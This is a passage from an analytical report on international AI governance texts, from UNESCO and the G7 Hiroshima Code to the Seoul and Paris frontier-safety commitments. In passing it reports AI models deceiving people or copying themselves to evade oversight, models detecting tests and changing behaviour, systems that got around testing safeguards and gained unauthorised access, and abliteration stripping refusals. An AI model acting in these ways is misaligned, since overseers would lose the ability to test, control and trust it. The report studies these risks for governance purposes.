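| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to a named AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy ensuring that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Human rights impact assessments | 7% |
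| Ethical impact assessments | 5% |
| A register of the AI models in use | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

The third row is the closest test of paragraph 35, and fewer than one in six companies pass it. A company without a list of its models would also find it hard to show who is responsible for each one. Even companies that look for risks often do not disclose who would act on them. Of the 836 that reported any impact assessment, only 28.7 percent also reported a policy on human oversight.

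These figures measure what companies disclose, and some companies surely do more than they publish. A bank may keep a careful register of its models and see no reason to mention it. But the lack of disclosure is itself a problem for accountability, because investors and customers cannot judge controls they don't know about.

The study does not show whether the Recommendation has changed company behaviour, because this was the study's first year and there is no earlier data for comparison. Among companies that named a framework, 53 percent cited the EU's AI Act, although nearly half of these companies operate outside the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to adhere to a framework with legal force. That is plausible, but many of these companies sell in the EU and have to follow the Act anyway, so by citing it they are partly just saying that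 they obey the law.

### The United States is leaving UNESCO

The United States was not a member when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. It had left at the end of 2018 and returned in July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again. It objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes and to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member. Its objections did not concern AI. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so in early December 2026 the United States was still a member and was due to leave on 31 December.

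After that date the Recommendation will no longer be addressed to the American government, which will no longer have to report on it. This matters because several of the leading AI developers are American, and the Recommendation relies on governments to make companies follow it. Other states can still apply it to American companies within their own territory, as paragraph 42 envisages, but they would have less influence over what a developer does in California before it releases a model.

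### Two United Nations texts from 2024

Under President Biden, the United States proposed a different UN text, General Assembly resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution covers only non-military AI and, like most General Assembly resolutions, is not legally binding.

Resolution 78/265 divides duties much as the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights do. Under those principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. The resolution encourages states to develop rules and promote the testing of AI systems before deployment, and it encourages companies to obey the law and follow the Guiding Principles. Its firmest passage calls on states,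 and on others "where applicable", to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it leaves states and companies to judge which systems those are.

The Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted on 22 September 2024, covers digital technology in general. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO describe it as a non-binding framework of common expectations for states and others. States commit to safeguards against harm to human rights, including oversight and remedies. Technology companies make no commitments in the text, but states call on them to carry out human rights due diligence, prevent abuses and provide remedies. States also call on companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models and label AI-generated content.

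States also promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. Neither has the authority to inspect a company or rule on who was responsible for an accident. The Assembly plans to review the Compact at a high-level meeting in the session that begins in September 2027.

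## The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct: developers report on themselves

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process. It produced two voluntary texts for organisations that build advanced AI, a set of Guiding Principles and a longer Code of Conduct, which the G7 (2023) welcomed in its leaders' statement of 30 October. Both texts build on the OECD's principles. Since 2025, the OECD has published reports in which organisations describe how they follow the Code.

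### Two texts with the same eleven headings

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* are for organisations that develop or use the most advanced AI systems, and they extend to all AI actors "when and as applicable". The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of these systems, whether companies, universities or public bodies. Neither text sets a threshold for "most advanced", so developers decide for themselves whether the Code applies to them.

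The headings are almost identical, but the Code has more detail under most of them. Both texts call for a mix of internal and independent external tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The Code adds that testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release. It also lists dangers that developers should look for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

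The Code is weaker than the principles on training data. Under the principles, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the Code lists transparency as only one of several measures they could take. The Code encourages safeguards for copyrighted content, but a novelist who can't find out what is in a dataset will have trouble telling whether a developer respected her copyright.

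The strength of the wording also varies within the Code. Most actions use "should" and some use "are encouraged to", but in a few places organisations "commit" to something, such as devoting attention to the listed dangers "as appropriate". Governments wrote those sentences, and a company that has never endorsed the Code has promised nothing. (In the Seoul commitments of 2024, by contrast, companies made the promises themselves.)

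The G7 addresses deployers mainly in a third text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. It applied the eleven principles to all actors "when and as relevant and appropriate", while accepting that only developers can carry out some parts. It also added a twelfth principle, on improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. A hospital that uses an AI program would have to work out for itself which of the twelve it should follow. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024), G7 digital ministers endorsed the full package on 1 December 2023.

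### Which actions an outsider can check

The table groups the eleven actions by stage, though only roughly, because some of them apply throughout a system's life.

| Stage | Actions in the Code | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Identify and reduce risks (1); manage training data, protect personal data and intellectual property (11) | Little, unless the developer publishes its tests |
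| After release | Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse (2) | Whether the public has a way to report problems |
| Disclosure | Report on capabilities and limitations (3); share information about incidents (4); disclose risk policies (5); make AI-generated content identifiable (7) | Whether the reports and policies exist, and whether content carries a watermark or similar marker |
| Security | Protect models, servers and data (6) | Very little without access to the company |
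| Research and wider aims | Prioritise safety research (8) and global challenges (9); support technical standards (10) | Whether some activity exists, but not whether it is enough |

Action 3 is the easiest to check. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, and the Code lists what the report should include, such as details of safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of red-teaming. Anyone can look for the report and compare it with the list. A developer could still avoid some of the duty by deciding that a release was not "significant" or by writing one vague paragraph on each item.

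Action 6 is also fairly precise, but only an auditor with access to the company could check it. It calls for limiting access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and for a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal the weights. Action 2, by contrast, only encourages developers "to consider" ways for outsiders to find and report flaws, such as paying people who discover them. A company could therefore consider the idea, reject it and still have followed the Code.

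None of the eleven actions contains a deadline or a pass mark. The firmest limit on releasing a dangerous model comes before the numbered list, where the Code rules out systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". If a developer found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, this passage would be a strong argument against release, but the developer itself would judge whether the risk was substantial.

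### What the Code leaves to governments

Under both October texts, jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementation. This allowed the EU, which was then negotiating its binding AI Act, to support the same code as governments that preferred voluntary rules. The G7 also presented the Code as a stopgap for organisations to follow while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, but set no deadline for those approaches and no minimum that governments should adopt. A government can therefore do nothing and still be consistent with the text, or it can decide whether to turn any of the actions into law, who should inspect developers and what the penalty should be.

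Some governments have used the principles to advise companies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has included the principles for all AI actors in guidelines for businesses that work with advanced AI. Canada's industry department, ISED, explains the principles to smaller firms in its *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*.

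Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the decisive role in implementing soft law on AI, even when companies and others take part. The Hiroshima Code only partly fits this argument. Governments can add binding rules at any time, but until they do, developers both implement the Code and report on their own compliance.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether G7 governments keep their own promises. It selects commitments from each summit and scores every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for non-compliance. The scores cover only what governments do, so a member could earn +1 for promoting the Code even if no developer in the country followed it.

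### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 promised in the Code to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable". In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it gave the task to the OECD. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the aim as monitoring organisations' voluntary use of the Code. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and opened it to all eligible organisations in February 2025.

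The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about AI systems
- governance and incidents
- identifying AI-generated content
- safety research
- wider benefits, such as digital literacy

Organisations answer almost all of the 39 questions in their own words. Some questions are specific, such as whether the organisation has a programme to detect insider threats. Others leave difficult problems to the developer, such as how to define "unreasonable" risks, which the OECD's own safety principle does not define. None of the questions mentions biological weapons or self-copying models, although the Code lists both.

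An organisation has to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and should report again at least every 12 months. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD Secretariat checks that the respondent is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. The Secretariat does not check whether the answers are true. It then publishes the whole report online.

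Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire can have their names and logos shown on an OECD webpage. The framework's only penalty is removal from that page, which the OECD may impose if an organisation stops reporting, knowingly gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. The Secretariat does not verify answers, so it would probably have to learn of a false one from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

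### Who has reported

The OECD published 25 reports in the first round, between February and December 2025, and another 35 in the second round by the end of November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have taken part, but Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have not filed a report in either round. The list contains no Chinese developers.

The second round used a new version of the questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) launched in Paris on 28 May, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Version 2.0 divides the reporting by role, with different questions for model developers, firms that build applications on models, and deployers. It also covers AI agents. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that respondents now choose some answers from a list instead of writing them all, which should make reports easier to compare.

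Organisations have promised reports more readily than they have filed them. By the time version 2.0 launched, the ministry counted 57 organisations that had promised to use it. Three of these, Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed a report under the new version by the end of November. Amazon had filed its first report in October 2025, and SoftBank's only report dated from April 2025.

The number of participants is also a poor guide to how much of advanced AI development the framework covers, because another small firm's report is of little help to someone who wants to know how Meta tests its models. A Korean preparatory school has reported in both rounds, and the Paris transport operator RATP joined in the second. The OECD designed version 2.0 to attract smaller firms, and it succeeded. None of the first 25 reports came from France, but ten of the next 35 did, which suggests that encouragement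 from the government holding the G7 presidency can bring in participants.

### What a reader can learn from the reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model becomes able to do certain dangerous things. Larger technology firms described more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Watermarking and similar tools were still uncommon, and mostly larger firms were trying them out.

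The OECD also found that companies selling to consumers often published documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses tended to disclose information through contracts. A hospital that buys a program may therefore learn about the program's weaknesses, but its patients probably won't. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD look at 19 reports, described transparency about training data as inconsistent, especially among suppliers to businesses.

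The organisations reported on themselves, so these findings are better evidence of what developers consider good practice than of what they do. Reporting may still have some effect on behaviour. Several participants told the OECD that filling in the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what inside their organisation and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

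Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. Their objection is reasonable as long as nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admitted a weakness could rank below one that hid it. But customers and investors would find it easier to pressure a careless developer if they could compare it with others.

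Two answers to the same question show how much the reports vary. The OECD asked organisations how they test whether a system is fit to move beyond the development stage. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in several paragraphs. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. The report also names independent evaluators (outside bodies that test a developer's models), such as METR and Apollo.

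Readers learn from this answer that outsiders had early access to at least one important model, but not what they found in GPT-4o or whether OpenAI changed or delayed the model as a result. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models and their tests.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence directing readers to a section of the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same, including the one on insider threats. Under the Secretariat's three checks, a working link counts as much as a written answer of several paragraphs. Readers who follow the links may find what they want, but Anthropic can rewrite those pages at any time, so the OECD's copy is a poor record of what the company claimed in April 2025.

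Anthropic made one claim in the report that anyone can test, which is that it publishes a system card, or an addition to an existing one, with each model release. When a new Claude model comes out, a reader can look for the card and compare it with the list under action 3.

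## Declarations from Bletchley to Paris: states and frontier developers share the duty

Two days after the G7 welcomed the Hiroshima Code, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, as did a smaller meeting on the subject in Paris in November 2026. The strictest texts from these meetings deal with frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. China, which is not in the G7, signed some of the texts, and AI companies signed others.

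### Bletchley puts developers first

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Its main sentence on safety assigns developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for making it safe, especially when a system is unusually powerful and potentially harmful.

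The declaration mentions safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet this responsibility, but it does not specify which tests a developer should run or what result should keep a model off the market. It also lists several dangers, such as cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology and systems that escape human control. Although it gives developers a strong responsibility for safety, it only encourages "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

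States took on few obligations. They resolved to cooperate, to support a network of researchers and to build "respective risk-based policies", which could differ from country to country. No state promised to inspect developers, and a government could meet most of the declaration by funding research and attending the next summit. States also agreed to consider the value of a "pro-innovation" approach. Natorski sees this pairing of great opportunity and serious danger as typical of international texts on AI, and cites Bletchley as one example.

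Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, read the main sentence more broadly, as placing the strong responsibility on both well-resourced technology companies and the governments of the countries that house them. This reading has a good practical basis, because a host government is usually the only government that can stop a company before it releases a model. The wording gives it less support, because it refers to actors "developing" frontier capabilities, and a government could reply that it only has a developer within its borders.

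### Ministers in Seoul promise to find thresholds

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its two main texts for states are both in the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed neither, but the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' commitments described below.

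The ministers reaffirmed the "particular responsibility" of developers but described their own role in more detail than the Bletchley text. They recognised that it was up to them to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries. They also recognised their "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks.

The ministers' most specific plan was to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model could give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade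 human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers stated an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Shared thresholds would have let outsiders judge a developer by a standard it had not written itself.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, step by step

Sixteen organisations agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in Seoul. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu from China. According to the UK government's page for the commitments, four more had joined by 7 February 2025.

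Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the summit in France. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy texts, has a copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that sets out what these frameworks should contain. An invented company that worries about biological weapons can illustrate the steps:

1. The company assesses the model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It might measure how much the model helps volunteers to plan the production of a virus.
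2. It sets a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The threshold might be a model that can guide someone with no scientific training through the whole process. The company should explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of situations it would not tolerate.
3. It explains how it will keep the risk below the threshold. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious users and protect the model's weights from thieves.
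4. It sets out what it will do if the model reaches the threshold. It may go on only if it assesses that the risk left over after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The fourth step goes beyond the OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts because a company promises in advance to give up a product. The word "develop" also matters, since a company that promised only not to deploy a dangerous model could still finish training it and use it internally.

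The remaining commitments support these steps. Companies should invest in better ways of assessing risk, assign staff and resources to the work, and tell the public how they are carrying it out. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

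All of this applies only to frontier AI, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models have fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to assess, though it would still have promised to publish a framework.

### The company chooses the threshold and judges the breach

Each company sets its own thresholds, which the law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, describes as the points at which the company itself would consider a risk intolerable. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them has a veto. Its thresholds should also fit international agreements that its home government has joined.

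The company also judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said the companies' role was to set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their model", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies agreed to have a limit, but each decides where it is and when it applies.

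This arrangement had some justification in 2024. Developers knew their models better than any government did, and the science of testing for severe risks was immature, according to the commitments. If governments had insisted on agreeing on common thresholds first, companies might have had no published limits for several years.

However, a company can make its promise easy to keep. The invented company above set its threshold at a model that guides a beginner through the *whole* process of making a virus, so it could release a model that helps with nine steps out of ten and still comply with its framework. A stricter competitor might set its threshold at five steps and lose customers as a result.

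The commitments reduce this problem a little by requiring that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, which on paper rules out the vaguest limits. But an outsider needs access to the model to make that assessment, and the text does not guarantee it. Companies only have to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could truthfully answer that they are not.

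The second of the Seoul commitments' three main aims is that organisations are "accountable" for safety, but the only commitment under it concerns internal governance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which requires that others can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification, and that this body can impose consequences. The published frameworks go some way towards meeting the first condition, but the commitments provide no body that could meet the other two.

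Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, from American rules on medical devices to a model based on nuclear inspections, and finds that the voluntary commitments of frontier developers have the weakest institutional design. He includes them because he thinks they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. His ratings are the judgements of one analyst, and he acknowledges that six cases cannot show why the weakest design goes with the most capable models. He adds that even with an honest company and an independent judge, a model might appear to be below a threshold when it is not, because recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

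### Did the companies keep their promises?

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. In March 2025 METR, one of the outside evaluators that OpenAI named in its Hiroshima report, counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, IBM and Zhipu were among the signatories not counted.

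Counting xAI among the twelve is generous, because its document was a draft for future models. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed the May deadline, and published it in August 2025. Still, the twelve included most of the companies with the strongest models at the time, so the commitments did produce public documents from the companies where they were most useful. The companies that published nothing faced no penalty.

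Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over what the commitments required after the frameworks were published. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, but did not publish a model card, its report on the model and its safety, until 16 April. Critics said the six-page card lacked detail, and Google added more later that month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through safety checks, including by outside testers.

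Both sides had a case because the commitments are imprecise. Signatories affirm that they will publicly report what their models can and cannot do, but the text does not set a date for the report or define deployment. If a model is deployed once the public can use it, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing much about its safety, but if an experimental release does not count, Google reported early. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat public access as deployment. Nobody, including the two governments that had announced the commitments, had the authority to settle the question.

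Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. Some changes made them stricter. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Others loosened them or made them conditional on what competitors do:

- In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
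- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic's argument is serious, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from other companies' models. But it applies equally to every signatory's promise in Seoul. Each promised to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, and that promise was only worth making if it would hold when stopping would hurt the company. Under the commitments, companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes in public, so a company can weaken its promise to stop and still claim to be following the text. Developers have less freedom to abandon their safety frameworks where the law now requires them to have one.

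### Safety recedes in Paris and New Delhi

Ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds by the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, contained none. It praised the earlier summits for their work on safety and only noted the companies' voluntary commitments. Most of it concerned access to AI, jobs, energy use and development. About sixty signatories, including China and India, supported it.

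The United States and the United Kingdom, which had hosted or strongly backed the earlier safety texts, refused to sign the new one, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Signing would have added little to either government's duties.

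The United States, the United Kingdom, China and more than eighty other countries and organisations supported the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. It concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI and set no limits on dangerous models. Companies signed a separate text, the *New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments*, agreeing to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment involves holding back a model, but the testing has some value for safety, because safeguards that work in English can fail in Hindi or Swahili.

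### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked for much more. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb's office published on 21 September. According to its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries joined the call at its launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among them.

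The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three requests, each to a different group:

| Who should act | What the leaders asked for |
|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks |
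| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions |
| UN member states | Building on existing bodies, and exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |

The leaders' first request is for "mandatory" testing, but they address it to companies, and a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the request as a call for mandatory testing, which is the natural reading. However, only governments can mandate testing, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws.

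The third request takes up the thresholds that ministers had planned to identify in Seoul. It adds that an international institution would convene states if a threshold were crossed. But the institution is still only an idea to "explore", and the Call does not specify who would set the thresholds or whether the institution could require anything of companies.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

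On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it a day later as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It cites both the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control.

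The Dutch copy lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the day of the meeting, lacks Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society bodies. The Canadian version describes the list as open to new endorsements. It also omits "verification" from the matters on which the signatories want immediate results, while the French and Dutch copies include it.

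Governments and companies signed the same document, but they did not take on the same duties, and the strength of the wording varies from one subject to the next:

| Subject | Who promises | Wording | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | All signatories | "Commit to ensure strict compliance" | Applies to standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | Commit to "support" it | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
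| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "Commit to implement" | Covers operations within the developer's control |
| Removal of safeguards by others | Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" | No action specified |
| Incident reporting | All signatories | "Recognize the value" of better arrangements | No deadline and no named recipient |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | "Commit to offer" | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
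| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "Recognize the need" to clarify it | No rule on who should pay |

The promise on standards is the largest change from Seoul, where each company wrote its own limits. In Paris, the companies promised to comply strictly with standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, this is a step towards delegation, since someone other than the developer would decide what is safe enough.

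How much the promise changes depends on what the authorities do. It adds little where a safety standard is already law, because companies have to follow it anyway, or where a country has no standard to comply with. It adds most where an authority recognises a voluntary technical standard without making it compulsory, because a signatory could no longer treat that standard as optional. It is also unclear which country's authority is competent. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mainly in the United States, whose government did not sign, so the authorities of countries that did sign would have the same limited influence there as under the UNESCO Recommendation.

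The signatories hope to fill some of the gaps with a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could avoid a problem with the Hiroshima reports, which are hard to compare. The declaration gives no date for the framework or the repository.

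The declaration's paragraph on standards calls for "credible, competent and independent" evaluation by third parties, but a later paragraph weakens this by committing developers to support evaluation only where appropriate and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives evaluators two weeks of access before a release could argue that it need not give them three. The Call for Control had asked for evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, but the declaration does not require this.

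The Paris text makes developers responsible for shutdown mechanisms, whereas the OECD's principle 1.4 does not assign this responsibility to anyone. The Paris text also extends the duty to training and internal use, which matters because a model can do damage before any customer has it, for instance if a company uses it as an agent with access to its own computers.

The mechanism has to work only for operations the developer controls, which excludes copies of a model that the public has downloaded. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Developers acknowledge this risk in the declaration, along with the benefits of open models for research, but promise no particular response. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, release downloadable models.

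The declaration also does not specify when a developer should use the shutdown mechanism. Under the Seoul commitments, however, a company should not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its threshold. Five of the nine companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed both texts and so have promised both a shutdown mechanism and a rule for when to stop, although each sets its own threshold. The other four had not signed the Seoul commitments at the summit.

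The governments' firmest promise was to offer secure and confidential whistleblowing channels, through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could help with the main problem with the Seoul commitments, which is that outsiders have little chance of learning that a company has ignored its own threshold. An engineer who saw it happen could report it. But an engineer in San Francisco would have to report to a foreign government, which could do little if her employer dismissed her.

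The provisions on incidents are weaker. The signatories consider rapid alert systems essential and want to share timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, including warning signs that come before any harm. But their commitments are mostly to improve existing arrangements and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and "timely" sets no specific deadline.

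Governments recognised in the declaration that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Their stated aims were to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. These aims can lead to different laws, and the declaration does not specify which to adopt. Making developers pay for all damage from their models would protect victims well, and so might compulsory insurance. A cap on damages would give companies more certainty but leave some victims without full compensation.

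### Who stayed out

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon, xAI and Zhipu, which all signed in Seoul, are also missing from the list of signatories. The American government had made its own agreement with AI companies at the White House in September. The United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris the year before but joined this time, and has since proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

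The missing signatories weaken the declaration more than its qualified wording does. Its promises on shutdown mechanisms and strict compliance do not cover Google, one of the leading developers, and neither of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries has promised whistleblower channels. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Ministers had planned to prepare proposals for such limits by February 2025.

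A company that refuses to sign a declaration may still support limits. On 2 December 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Google had stayed out of the Paris Declaration less than a month earlier. A company may reasonably prefer a law that binds its competitors over a pledge that binds only those who sign, but until governments pass such a law, it remains free to set its own limits.

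## The United States: company pledges made at the White House in 2023 and 2026

Many of the developers that signed the Seoul and Paris texts are American, and their own government has also relied mainly on promises. Companies made pledges to the White House under President Biden in July 2023 and a second, shorter set under President Trump in September 2026. A few months earlier, the Trump administration had invited developers to let the government examine their models before release.

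### The eight pledges of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledges are older than the Hiroshima Code, and several of the Code's actions closely resemble them.

The introduction to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains the pledges, gives companies "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before the public can use them. The pledges themselves are more modest:

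| Pledge | What the companies promised | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test models, with outside experts, for dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying | No pass mark |
| 2. Sharing information | Join or set up a forum on safety standards and new risks | No rule on what to share |
| 3. Security | Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders | No outside inspection |
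| 4. Reports from outsiders | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses | No promise to fix what they find |
| 5. AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or similar markers | Audio and visual content only |
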